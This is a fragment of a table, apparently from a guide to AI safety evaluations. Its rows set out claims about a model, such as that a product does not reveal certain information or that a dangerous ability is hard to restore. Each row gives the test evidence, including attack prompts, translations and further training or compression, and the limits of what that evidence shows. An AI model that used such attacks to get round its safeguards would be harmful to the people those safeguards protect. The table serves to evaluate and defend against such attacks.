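| The product doesn't reveal this information | None; the developer states the range of prompts and an acceptable rate | Many sampled replies from the complete product, including rewordings, translations and attacks | That the parameters don't hold the information, or that a copy without the filters is safe |
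| A dangerous ability is hard to restore | A model trained on filtered data | Further training with a stated amount of data and computation; compression | That a better-equipped attacker would fail |
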